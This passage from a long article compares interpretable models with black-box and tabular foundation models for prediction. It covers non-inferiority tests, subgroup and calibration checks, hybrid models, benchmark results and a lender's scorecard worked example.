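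The lender needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption. *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains that in non-inferiority testing the null hypothesis is that the new method is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, so the data have to rule out an unacceptable loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a candidate model has some practical advantage over a reference model, such as being easier to interpret. With the tolerance as the margin and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the scorecard, the condition is

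observed gap + 1.645 × standard error < tolerance

Here the left-hand side is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.55, or 1.7 points. This exceeds the lender's tolerance of half a point, so the lender cannot accept the scorecard. Even a tolerance of one point would be too low. With the same observed gap and rate of disagreement, showing that the loss is below one point would take about 40,000 test loans.

Equivalence is a stricter claim than non-inferiority, because it also rules out the simple model being better by more than the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests it with two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, which requires the whole 90 per cent interval to lie within the margin on both sides of zero. A lender would not mind a scorecard that beats the baseline, so non-inferiority is enough.

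Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, applied both tests to a US telephone survey. They compared ten models that identify which respondents have had a heart attack, and set the margin in advance at 0.005 AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. After they removed two features that gave the answer away, their EBM, a GAM fitted by boosting, scored 0.8430. The best model, TabICL, scored 0.8440. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts on a new table by reading its training rows as context.

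The EBM was non-inferior to all nine alternatives and equivalent to eight. It beat the ninth, another foundation model, TabPFN, by 0.0042 (90 per cent interval 0.0031 to 0.0053). It was not shown to be equivalent to TabPFN because it might have been better by slightly more than the margin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could use such a small margin because each test set had about 88,000 respondents.

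One version of Krishnamoorthy's method, which builds compact models from short patterns and interaction terms, had an average AUC 0.012 lower than XGBoost's over 40 datasets and did worse on 23 of them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22 after correction for multiple comparisons), but he is right to present the result as a trade-off between compactness and performance, because a lender willing to accept a loss of at most 0.005 could not treat the two methods as equals.

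Researchers who cannot agree on a margin can report the smallest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the scorecard, that is 1.7 points, which readers can compare with their own tolerance. Researchers can also tie the margin to the baseline. In an engineering application, *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) sets it at one fifth of the baseline's smallest error on any test case. A fifth of the lender's 11.0 per cent would be 2.2 points, more than four times the loss of accuracy the lender can tolerate, so this rule is a poor substitute for knowing what errors cost.

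### Other measures, subgroups and later data

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose refusing a good borrower costs the lender one unit and missing a default costs ten. Suppose also that 20 of the 68 loans that only the baseline got right were defaults, as were 30 of the 52 that only the scorecard got right. The scorecard's errors on the 68 loans then cost 20 × 10 + 48 = 248 units, and the baseline's errors on the 52 loans cost 30 × 10 + 22 = 322 units. The scorecard therefore loses the lender less money, even though it makes 16 more errors.

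In the heart attack survey, accuracy would have been almost useless, because predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 94.3 per cent of the time. The AUC is more informative, but the choice of measure can still change the conclusion. On the full set of features, TabICL beat the EBM by 0.0006 in AUC and by 0.008 in the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged people who are true cases. Only the second difference exceeds a tolerance of 0.005, although scores on that measure also varied by about 0.006 between splits.

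A lender that sets interest rates from predicted risks also needs calibration, meaning that about 10 per cent of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 per cent should default. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained the EBM and the other conventional models with extra weight on the rare positive cases, and the predicted probabilities were off by 0.23 to 0.29 on average. The black-box foundation models, trained without such weights, were off by only 0.01. The EBM's larger error came from the weights, and it fell to 0.003 when the researchers refitted the model without them. Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one primary measure before the experiment and to report the secondary ones whether or not the new method does well on them.

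An average can also hide a loss for a few people. A gap of half a point overall could be five points for a tenth of the applicants and nothing for the rest, so the lender should repeat the comparison within each group that matters. At the cut-off chosen for the survey, the EBM detected about 75 per cent of women's past heart attacks and 89 per cent of men's. XGBoost had almost the same disparity, so switching to it would not have helped. Editing the EBM's curves and adjusting its cut-offs reduced the average difference from 12.8 points to 1.0, about as well as conventional corrections did.

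The gap may change again on later data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to the following year's survey, using only the features available in both years. The EBM's AUC had been 0.0012 below the best model's and was now 0.0016 below. The small change is reassuring, but the test covers only one later year of the same survey. Parikh points to neural networks that performed alike on held-out data and then behaved very differently when the data changed. A lender can run a test like the survey one by training models on older loans and comparing them on the most recent ones.

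### What the best baseline leaves unknown

Even the best baseline can be much less accurate than is possible. In one of Krishnamoorthy's synthetic datasets, the label depends on two pairs of features among a hundred. XGBoost scored an AUC of 0.881, while his compact model scored 0.960 and an EBM 0.956. An analyst who stopped at a simple model that matched XGBoost would have missed most of the available improvement. In another dataset, the label depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even) in two groups of three features. All six methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, barely better than guessing, so the gap was close to zero even though a rule for the labels existed.

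Leaving out a strong baseline can hide most of an accuracy gap. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), Tong Wang and Qihang Lin predicted whether customers would accept a coupon offered in their car. The best readable tree was right on 67.8 per cent of test cases and XGBoost on 70.3 per cent, so an analyst who tried only XGBoost as a baseline would have found a gap of 2.5 points. AdaBoost, an older boosting method, was right on 77.4 per cent, which makes the gap 9.6 points. Some of that larger gap may be luck, since the test set had only about 400 cases.

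A baseline can be handicapped in less obvious ways than a missing algorithm. TabPFN, the only model that clearly scored below the EBM in the survey, used samples of 10,000 rows at a time, while TabICL used all 265,240 training rows. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute TabPFN's lower score to the sampling. They also created artificial positive cases to balance the classes, a standard practice in this field, and AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.809. A baseline trained that way would have scored below plain logistic regression, which reached 0.8405.

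The baseline's accuracy can also be unrealistically high. With all features included, all ten models in the survey scored about 0.89, more than a real screening programme could expect. They scored this high because two of the features were a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. People often get these as a result of a heart attack, so they are of little use for finding undiagnosed cases. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, ten times the margin.

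### When to keep searching

Whether the lender should accept the scorecard, keep the boosted trees or search again depends on four quantities. Let H be the yearly harm from the scorecard's extra errors, O the yearly cost of opacity, C the cost of the search and p the probability that it finds a scorecard about as accurate as the baseline. Without a search, the lender would choose whichever model costs less, so a successful search saves the smaller of H and O. The search is worth its cost in the first year if

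p × min(H, O) > C

Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a year, an average error costs $1,000, and a readable model would avoid $50,000 a year in disputes and audits. With a gap of 0.8 points, the scorecard makes 80 more errors a year, so H is $80,000 and the boosted trees are cheaper. A search that costs $5,000 is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of success.

The same figures give a tolerance of half a point. At that gap, the scorecard's 50 extra errors cost exactly as much as the opacity of the boosted trees. Where the law forbids an opaque model, O is effectively infinite and the scorecard is the better choice at any gap, but further searching may still be worthwhile because it can reduce H.

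The chance that another search will succeed depends on what the lender has already tried. It is small if a solver has already proved the scorecard optimal on the training data, and higher if the lender only rounded the weights of a logistic regression. It should fall after each failed search. The harm is also uncertain, since the interval of −0.3 to 1.9 points could mean anything from a saving of about $30,000 a year to a loss of about $190,000. Checking both models on more past loans may therefore be a better use of $5,000 than another search.

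Extra errors in a test may also not lead to the same number of extra bad decisions. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a less accurate model need not make decisions less accurate, because people and organisations act on its predictions. A loan officer who can read a scorecard might notice that someone has entered an applicant's debt twice. The officer might also overrule correct predictions, so a lender that relies on this argument should measure the accuracy of the final decisions made with each model.

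### Finding the cause of a remaining gap

Incomplete optimisation is the easiest cause to check. If the solver stopped before proving its result optimal, the lender can run it longer or start it from a different scorecard, and see whether the training error falls. If the solver finished, the lender can try more cut-offs for income and debt, since the proof covers only the cut-offs the solver was given.

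Missing interactions leave a different trace. The lender can fit boosted trees that ask one question each, which cannot combine features, and then allow two questions on each path. If held-out error falls sharply, the scorecard probably needs a term for some pair of features. To find the pair, Krishnamoorthy compares what two features reveal together with what they reveal separately:

interaction = I(both features; label) − I(first; label) − I(second; label)

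Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the earlier example, where loans default when exactly one of two conditions holds, each condition alone gives no information about default, but the two together give one bit, which is enough to determine whether a loan defaults. The interaction is therefore one bit. A method that first removes features with no individual value would discard both conditions. When Krishnamoorthy chose pairs by individual value instead of by interaction, the average AUC over his 40 datasets fell from 0.902 to 0.853.

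The term must also have the right form. On a dataset with a rule based on remainders after division, his method scored 0.710 when it added products, sums and differences of features, and 0.997 when it looked for patterns in ranges of values.

Poor features can cause a gap when a complex model can build a useful feature from the raw columns and the interpretable model can't. Boosted trees can approximate the ratio of debt to income with many small steps, while a scorecard with eight items cannot. If the gap closes when the lender adds the ratio as a column for both models, the scorecard only lacked a feature. If neither model predicts well, the table may lack the relevant facts, and Parikh notes that more rows of the same kind will not supply them. In the survey, removing one feature, previous stroke, lowered each model's AUC by about 0.008, nearly twice the difference between the best and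 worst of the ten models. Looking for better features may therefore improve accuracy more than looking for a better model.

### Sending only the hard cases to a black box

If a gap remains after these checks, the lender need not use the same model for everyone. A hybrid model applies readable rules to the cases they cover and sends the rest to a black box. Wang proposed the idea in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018), and defined a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases that its interpretable part handles. If the black box stays the same,

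loss of accuracy = transparency × (error rate of the rules − error rate of the black box)

with both error rates measured on the cases that the rules cover. At a transparency of 70 per cent, the rules could err on 0.7 points more of their cases than the black box would, and the lender would still be within half a point overall.

Wang and Lin measured how accuracy changes as rules or a linear model take over more cases from a standard model. On census data about income, accuracy hardly changed until they handled 50 per cent of cases. In a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules handled 80 per cent of cases and the hybrid's accuracy was 90.6 per cent, compared with 90.4 for XGBoost alone. Accuracy dropped quickly once the rules handled more than 80 per cent. On the coupon data and on records of police stops in New York, it fell steadily from the start.

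Ferry and colleagues replaced the heuristic search for rules with an exact one that guarantees a minimum transparency on the training data. On two census datasets, rules could handle about 70 per cent of people without loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS data, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone. One used three rules to classify 42.7 per cent of defendants and was right about 68.1 per cent of all defendants. The researchers suggest that the rules prevent some overfitting. Each COMPAS test set had only about 1,230 people, so the small gains are uncertain, but the pattern recurred with three black boxes.

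Rudin's own group now uses hybrids where single trees aren't accurate enough. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) accept that an accuracy gap remains on many datasets outside noisy domains. Their model is a sequence of sparse trees. Each tree predicts most of the cases that reach it and passes the others to the next, and a black box may handle the rest. They report accuracy similar to that of large ensembles, with most cases going through only one or a few trees.

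They also warn that, during training, a black box can look nearly perfect on rows it has memorised, so the trees learn to defer to it where it has overfitted. On new data, the black box's error rate on the deferred cases can be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the cases they keep. Some of this difference arises because the deferred cases are harder. To reduce the overfitting, the researchers train the black box on nearby cases as well as the deferred ones, with less weight on those further away. A lender should therefore check the accuracy of each part of a hybrid on held-out loans, as well as its overall accuracy.

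A hybrid also gives some people a readable decision and others an opaque one. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) tested four hybrid methods on three datasets and measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of readable decisions. In several cases the difference was close to 100 percentage points, meaning that rules decided for nearly everyone in one group and the black box decided for nearly everyone in another. Differences were usually largest when transparency was between 25 and 75 per cent. With one method on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally received fewer readable decisions than other groups.

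Ferry and colleagues' three COMPAS rules show how this can happen. Two apply only to people aged 30 or over and the third only to people aged 24 to 30, so the random forest classifies every defendant under 24.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the disparities by rejecting any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points on the training data. Most of the improvement carried over to test data, with little change in accuracy or in the number of rules. But the same person could still get a readable decision from one hybrid and an opaque decision from another of nearly equal accuracy, and this happened about as often with the limit as without it.

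## Benchmarks across many tabular datasets

Several groups have compared models across many datasets since 2025, and their results differ partly because they designed their studies differently. The gap between interpretable and black-box models depends on which interpretable models a study includes, since logistic regression usually trails boosted trees by more than an explainable boosting machine (EBM) does. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the black-box models and on where the data came from.

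### Readable models compared with one another

Kruschel and colleagues concentrated on GAMs. Among recent ones, they identified two, the EBM and a neural-network version called IGANN, that no rival beat on both accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues describe the Kruschel study as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between the two, but point out that it used a narrow selection of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model. Good results for GAMs don't show that a scorecard or a small tree would have done as well.

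Billa and colleagues' own study is much broader, with 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, as well as the 79 classification datasets. All come from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The researchers excluded synthetic datasets because many come from exact physics formulas, which would favour methods that search for formulas. They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four of these, including the EBM, are on both lists.

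On regression tasks, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently performed best. A dataset's characteristics helped predict which method would do best on it. On classification tasks, there was no stable ranking, and the same characteristics were no practical help in choosing a method. A lender predicting a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several kinds of interpretable model, much as Cecil and Mentch's results suggested.

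None of the sixteen methods is a black box, so the study can rank readable models but cannot measure the accuracy gap between them and black boxes. The ranking would be the same even if boosted trees beat all seven classifiers by two points on every dataset. The study also applies a loose standard for what counts as readable. It includes k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training rows. That procedure is easy to explain, but a person would have to search the whole table to check a prediction.

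### Where the gaps are small and where they are large

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, did include black boxes. They compared logistic regression and single decision trees with random forests, XGBoost and a neural network on seven datasets, using macro-F1. XGBoost beat the better of the two plain readable models every time, but by very different amounts:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Better of logistic regression and a tree | Lead in points |
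|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.716 | 0.701 | 1.5 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.750 | 0.735 | 1.5 |
| Census income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 2.8 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 3.6 |
| Car evaluation | 0.974 | 0.932 | 4.2 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.844 | 9.8 |
| Gesture phases | 0.638 | 0.448 | 19.0 |

German Credit has only 1,000 rows, so a lead of 1.5 points there could easily be chance. The leads on forest cover and gestures are too large to be chance. But the study did not include an EBM, so it cannot show how much smaller those leads would be against a richer interpretable model.

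Elhadri and colleagues offer a different remedy, a model called XNNTab that starts as an ordinary neural network. A sparse autoencoder, a second small network, converts the last hidden layer into a longer list of features, few of which should be active at once. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, and a rule learner then looks for a short description of each. XNNTab came within two points of XGBoost on six datasets, including gestures, and was 6.4 points behind on forest cover.

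The rules only partly describe the features. The rule for one feature in the census data is "unmarried, aged 22 or under, working at most 32 hours a week", which covers 38 per cent of the people who strongly activate it. The network computes the feature, and the rule plays no part in the prediction. On the forest cover data, an average prediction uses 115 active features, far too many for someone such as a loan officer to check.

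In July 2026, Krishnamoorthy compared methods, including an EBM, on 40 datasets and tuned each one by nested cross-validation. On the 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM (another boosted-tree program), 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. The compact models, RuleFit and Krishnamoorthy's two methods, averaged about 0.900 with 133 to 140 components each. The EBM needed 2,278 table cells, although a reader would look at its curves rather than the cells.

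These averages hide a wide range of results. The table gives AUC for ten of the datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Better boosted model | EBM | Best compact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.910 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5,404 | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Magic gamma (telescope signals) | 19,020 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
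| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7,214 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.781 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.837 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.796 | 0.843 | 0.852 |

The EBM equalled or beat the better boosted model on 13 of the 24 real datasets. It trailed by more than 0.01 on five: the first four in the table and a bank's marketing data. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of baseline. On wine quality, the EBM trailed LightGBM by 0.053, but an analyst who had tried only XGBoost, which scored 0.885, would have found a gap of 0.028.

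Most of the large gaps occurred where prediction was good but not perfect. The EBM did at least as well as the better boosted model on seven of the eight datasets where that model scored below 0.90. These include COMPAS, two credit tables and three medical ones. The EBM did at least as well on six of the other sixteen, including two that every method solved perfectly. This broadly fits Rudin's expectation that simple models match complex ones on noisy problems, although a low score can also come from a small sample.

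The boosted models and the EBM all scored an AUC of about 0.92 on FICO credit data, which looks odd because McTavish and colleagues could predict only about 71 per cent of outcomes in FICO data correctly. An AUC that high normally goes with a much higher accuracy, so the two studies may have used different versions of the features.

### How tabular foundation models raised the baseline

The baseline in all these comparisons was a boosted ensemble, a forest or a conventional neural network. Tabular foundation models are now a stronger baseline. Developers do most of the training in advance, usually on synthetic tables. To make each table, they draw a random graph in which each variable is a noisy function of others, then pick some variables as features and one as the label. They hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them from the remaining rows. After training on many such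 tables, the network can make predictions from a lender's past loans without further training.

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own models, gives the quantity that such a network approximates:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the labelled rows, x the new case, y its label and φ a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. How well the approximation works on real data depends on how closely the synthetic tables resemble that data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) improved only the synthetic tables used to train an existing model, TabICLv2, and raised its rating on regression tasks by 228 points.

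That rating comes from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark by Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues that accepts new entries as they appear. It has 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Each model gets an Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1000, and that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 per cent.

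Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so TabArena also reports improvability:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error by any model) / model's error

averaged over datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes the error is 1 − AUC. The figures below are from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September by the company Prior Labs, which makes the TabPFN models.

| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
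| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 11.8% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1352 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 20.6% |

CatBoost is another program for boosted trees, and "ensembled" means that the entry averages models with different settings. TabPFN-3.5's lead of 462 points over LightGBM implies that it would win about 93 per cent of the time. The difference in error is more modest. Judging from the average improvability, TabPFN-3.5's error is about

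1 − (1 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.070) ≈ 10 per cent

lower. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.80 on the lender's data, a reduction of that size would bring it to 0.82. By the same calculation, tuning and ensembling reduce LightGBM's own error by about 5 per cent, so changing to the foundation model brings about twice the gain.

Relative errors can exaggerate small differences between models, however. If one model has an AUC of 0.997 and another has 0.998, the second has a third less error, although few users would notice. Two datasets of this kind, on contaminated hazelnut spread and bankrupt Polish companies, account for most of the difference in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and Google's TabFM+.

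The TabArena baseline has moved quickly. In 2025 the tuned and ensembled LightGBM had a rating of 1532 and an improvability of 8.3 per cent. By September 2026 its rating had fallen to 1404 and its improvability had doubled, because the benchmark had added better models. The lowest error on an average dataset had dropped by about 9 per cent. Some of that drop is luck, since the minimum over more models is lower even if none of the new ones is really better.

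Five of TabArena's seven authors now belong to the TabPFN-3.5 team, but rival companies also report that foundation models are ahead of tuned trees. By 16 November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries, and *Seldon TFM family* puts Neuralk-AI's model Seldon fourth with a rating of 1904. Two other foundation models, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular, rank above it. Ratings from September and November are not directly comparable, since each depends on which models were on the leaderboard at the time.

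Linear models ranked near the bottom in 2025. The best one had a rating of 919 and an improvability of 30.6 per cent, which means its error was about a third higher than LightGBM's. The tables in *TabPFN-3.5* leave out linear models and EBMs, so a lender can take a baseline from that report but can't use it to measure the accuracy gap between the baseline and those interpretable models.

Foundation models lead less reliably on data that change over time. BeyondArena, a related benchmark, includes datasets where the test rows come later than the training rows, as when a model trained on past loans is applied to next year's. On those datasets, and on very large tables, tuned and ensembled conventional neural networks still scored higher than TabPFN-3.5. When Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on the datasets with later test rows. A lender should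 therefore keep some conventional models among its baselines.

Foundation models can also find rules that older baselines miss, such as parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even. All six of Krishnamoorthy's methods failed to learn a rule of this kind. Neuralk-AI tested foundation models on the parity of eight yes-or-no features, and three solved it, including two Seldon models. An analyst who used one of these three as the baseline would learn that such a rule exists and could look for a short way to write it.

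These models need no tuning, so a careless researcher is also less likely to understate how well they perform. The licence for TabPFN-3.5 lets a company evaluate the model on its own data but requires a commercial agreement before the company uses it for real decisions. A lender can therefore try it as a baseline before paying for it.

### Which findings of parity need rechecking

An EBM that matches boosted trees has matched the best baseline available a few years ago. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) lets us see how much the newer baseline changes the result. It compares readable models, tree ensembles and TabICLv2 on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

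| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | Best tree ensemble | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

On the TabArena and BeyondArena datasets, the EBM and the best tree ensemble are within 0.2 points of each other, which most readers would call parity. The EBM is behind TabICLv2 by 1.5 points on TabArena and 1.4 on BeyondArena, nearly three times our lender's tolerance. Models that rank above TabICLv2 on TabArena would probably widen the gap. The choice of readable model matters even more, since logistic regression is four to eight points behind the EBM.

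The design used by Eisenberg and colleagues probably favours the foundation model, because they used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and a network pretrained on synthetic tables should have its largest advantage when real rows are few. In the heart attack survey of Bin Tareaf and colleagues, with 265,240 training rows, TabICL's lead over the EBM was only 0.001 AUC. But a foundation model's lead is not always small on larger datasets. On TabArena's fifteen largest datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5 is almost 700 Elo points ahead of the best boosted trees.

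For regression, readable models seem unlikely to match the accuracy of even standard tree-based models. On 119 datasets, the EBM's average error was 12 per cent higher than CatBoost's and 25 per cent higher than TabICLv2's. Billa and colleagues rank EBMs among the most accurate readable methods for regression, so the other readable methods they ranked are unlikely to do much better.

The findings that most need rechecking are those where boosted trees or forests were the strongest baseline. Krishnamoorthy found a near-tie between the EBM and LightGBM, and McTavish and colleagues found sparse trees that matched 100 boosted trees. Semenova and colleagues found similar scores among five methods, also using older learners. These comparisons still hold for the models tested, but they no longer show that a readable model is close to the best achievable accuracy. Anyone with the original data can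 check this by running one foundation model on the same splits.

In several medical cases, including the heart attack survey and Krishnamoorthy's three small datasets, the more complex models did not perform best. On those three datasets, the better of his two compact methods beat the boosted trees by 0.017 to 0.056 AUC and the EBM by 0.005 to 0.009.

One of the three datasets appears to be the hepatitis data that Breiman used to argue for black boxes, because the numbers of patients and deaths match. On this dataset, a readable model scored 0.852 and XGBoost scored 0.796. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Krishnamoorthy did not test a random forest, the black box Breiman used, and each test fold had only 31 patients. Krishnamoorthy did not test a foundation model either. TabPFN-3.5 is also far ahead of boosted trees on TabArena's smaller datasets, so these medical results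 need rechecking too.

### Giving foundation models a readable last step

If foundation models predict best, one response is to make them easier to follow. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, found that much of their depth is unnecessary. On 171 classification datasets, they replaced half of each network's transformer blocks, its main processing layers, with a single linear map. The median drop in AUC was at most 0.002, and TabFM at half depth still beat tuned boosted trees. With only one block left, TabPFN-3's AUC fell by 0.009 on a set of intensive-care records. The reduced networks need less compute to run, but they are still far too large for a person to follow.

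Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed only the last step. Their method, KernelICL, uses the network of TabICL to convert each past case and the new case into a list of 512 numbers. It then gives each past case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new one, and averages the labels:

predicted probability = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

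The weights add up to one. If three past loans had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk would be 50 per cent.

On 55 datasets, the three versions of KernelICL averaged 82.8 to 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.1 per cent for TabICL in a single pass and 83.3 per cent when it averaged many passes. KernelICL compared less favourably in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests on CC-18, where the better of their two variants scored 82.6 per cent, below both the EBM and TabICLv2. On the TabArena datasets, it was only half a point below TabICLv2.

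The number of past cases that matter to a prediction is often very large. Miftachov and colleagues measure it by perplexity,

exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

which equals five when five cases have equal weight and the rest have none. With the smoothest weighting, the average perplexity was 29 per cent of the training rows. For a lender with 20,000 loans, that would be about 5,700 past borrowers per decision. A version that counts only the nearest neighbours, with their number chosen by cross-validation, used 12 per cent, or about 2,400. Restricting it to five neighbours makes the list short enough to read but lowers accuracy from 82.8 to 81.3 per cent, three times the loss that our lender would accept.

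Eisenberg and colleagues instead give each prediction its own linear formula. Their method, TICL³, works as follows.

1. Use TabICLv2 to predict a probability for each training row, with that row's own label hidden.
2. Fit one sparse linear model to these predictions for the whole table.
3. For a new case, find the 400 training rows that the network represents most similarly.
4. Fit a second linear model to the errors of the first on those 400 rows, giving the closest rows more weight.
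5. Add the two models and use the sum to predict.

Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. It was also more accurate than the EBM on all four collections, by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

The local correction provides much of this accuracy. On ten datasets, the linear model for the whole table classified 76.1 per cent of cases correctly, and adding the correction raised this to 89.9 per cent. A lender therefore couldn't use one formula for everyone. A faster variant, which blends linear models fitted in advance, gave every feature a coefficient of zero for 44 per cent of real cases, so it offered no reasons for those predictions.

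### Whether similar cases count as reasons

A loan officer can follow a small decision tree to its prediction without a computer and work out what would change that prediction. If the tree's rule is to refuse applicants whose debt is above a certain amount, an applicant just over that amount knows to reduce their debt.

With KernelICL, the loan officer can confirm that four of the five nearest borrowers defaulted, and that this is 80 per cent. But the officer cannot inspect why the network chose those five, because the choice depends on distances between lists of 512 unnamed numbers. Miftachov and colleagues place KernelICL's distance-based versions at their highest level of interpretability, together with ordinary nearest neighbours, although ordinary nearest neighbours measures distance in income, debt and other features that a person can inspect.

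TICL³ attaches numbers to named features, but these numbers do not reliably show what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose an applicant's formula gives debt a coefficient of zero. If the applicant pays off a loan, the network may select a different 400 borrowers, fit different coefficients and predict a different risk. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a small change in an applicant's features can change the explanation substantially. In synthetic tests where they knew which features determined each label, TICL³ averaged 0.54 out of 1 at identifying those features, which was better than the EBM's 0.46 but still far from reliable.

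The network counts against KernelICL and TICL³ because it takes part in every prediction. A small tree also comes from an algorithm that few people understand, but once the tree exists, nobody needs the algorithm to make or check a prediction.

Which cases a network relies on also depends on its design. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how three foundation models turn training rows into predictions. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it took a weighted vote among a handful of training rows. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged all the rows of each class and picked the class with the nearest average. Their accuracies are within about one point of each other, so the same loan refusal could be explained by a few past borrowers or by all of them, depending on which of two similarly accurate networks made it.

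Weights over past cases are still useful. Doctors and lawyers often reason from similar cases, and on the Pima diabetes data the neighbours that KernelICL chose were especially alike in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. An analyst can also use the weights to find a wrongly recorded label that distorts a prediction. Wrong labels can matter, since Biloš and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy by flipping the labels of the most influential rows. These are good reasons to prefer KernelICL to an unmodified network, but a lender that must tell applicants why it refused them and what they could change should still treat both methods as baselines for its scorecard.

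## Case studies in credit, justice, medicine and infrastructure

Benchmarks keep each dataset fixed, so they cannot measure what people gain by reading a model and correcting the data behind it, but studies of a single domain sometimes can. The longest record comes from credit scoring, where companies had commercial and legal reasons to keep models readable long before anyone called them interpretable.

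### Scorecards at Fair, Isaac

Bruce Hoadley's comment on Breiman's paper described how Fair, Isaac had built credit scores since the 1960s. In his simplified example, a card issuer has twelve months of bills and payments for each customer and wants to predict who will avoid serious delinquency over the next six months.

The company's engineers turned these 24 numbers into hundreds of readable facts, such as how often in the last six months a customer was more than two months late. They kept about 100 facts, cut each into about ten ranges, and divided the customers into about ten segments with a small tree. Each segment had its own scorecard, so the system had around 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible weights, although only one scorecard applied to each customer. Hoadley noted that statisticians would call such a scorecard a GAM. The engineers also added constraints, such as requiring the score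 to fall as certain kinds of delinquency increase.

He compared what he called the Fat Scorecard directly with a black box. A typical scorecard used about 15 facts, and he had 36 available. Logistic regressions using 27 to 36 of them all performed equally well on test data, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights. Adding interactions did not improve it. The Fat Scorecard did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had already fitted to the same data.

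It also beat the traditional, shorter scorecard, both on the original test data and on samples taken one, two and three years later. The additive form therefore did not reduce performance here, but shortening the scorecard did. Hoadley gave no error rates, and he worked for a company that sold scorecards.

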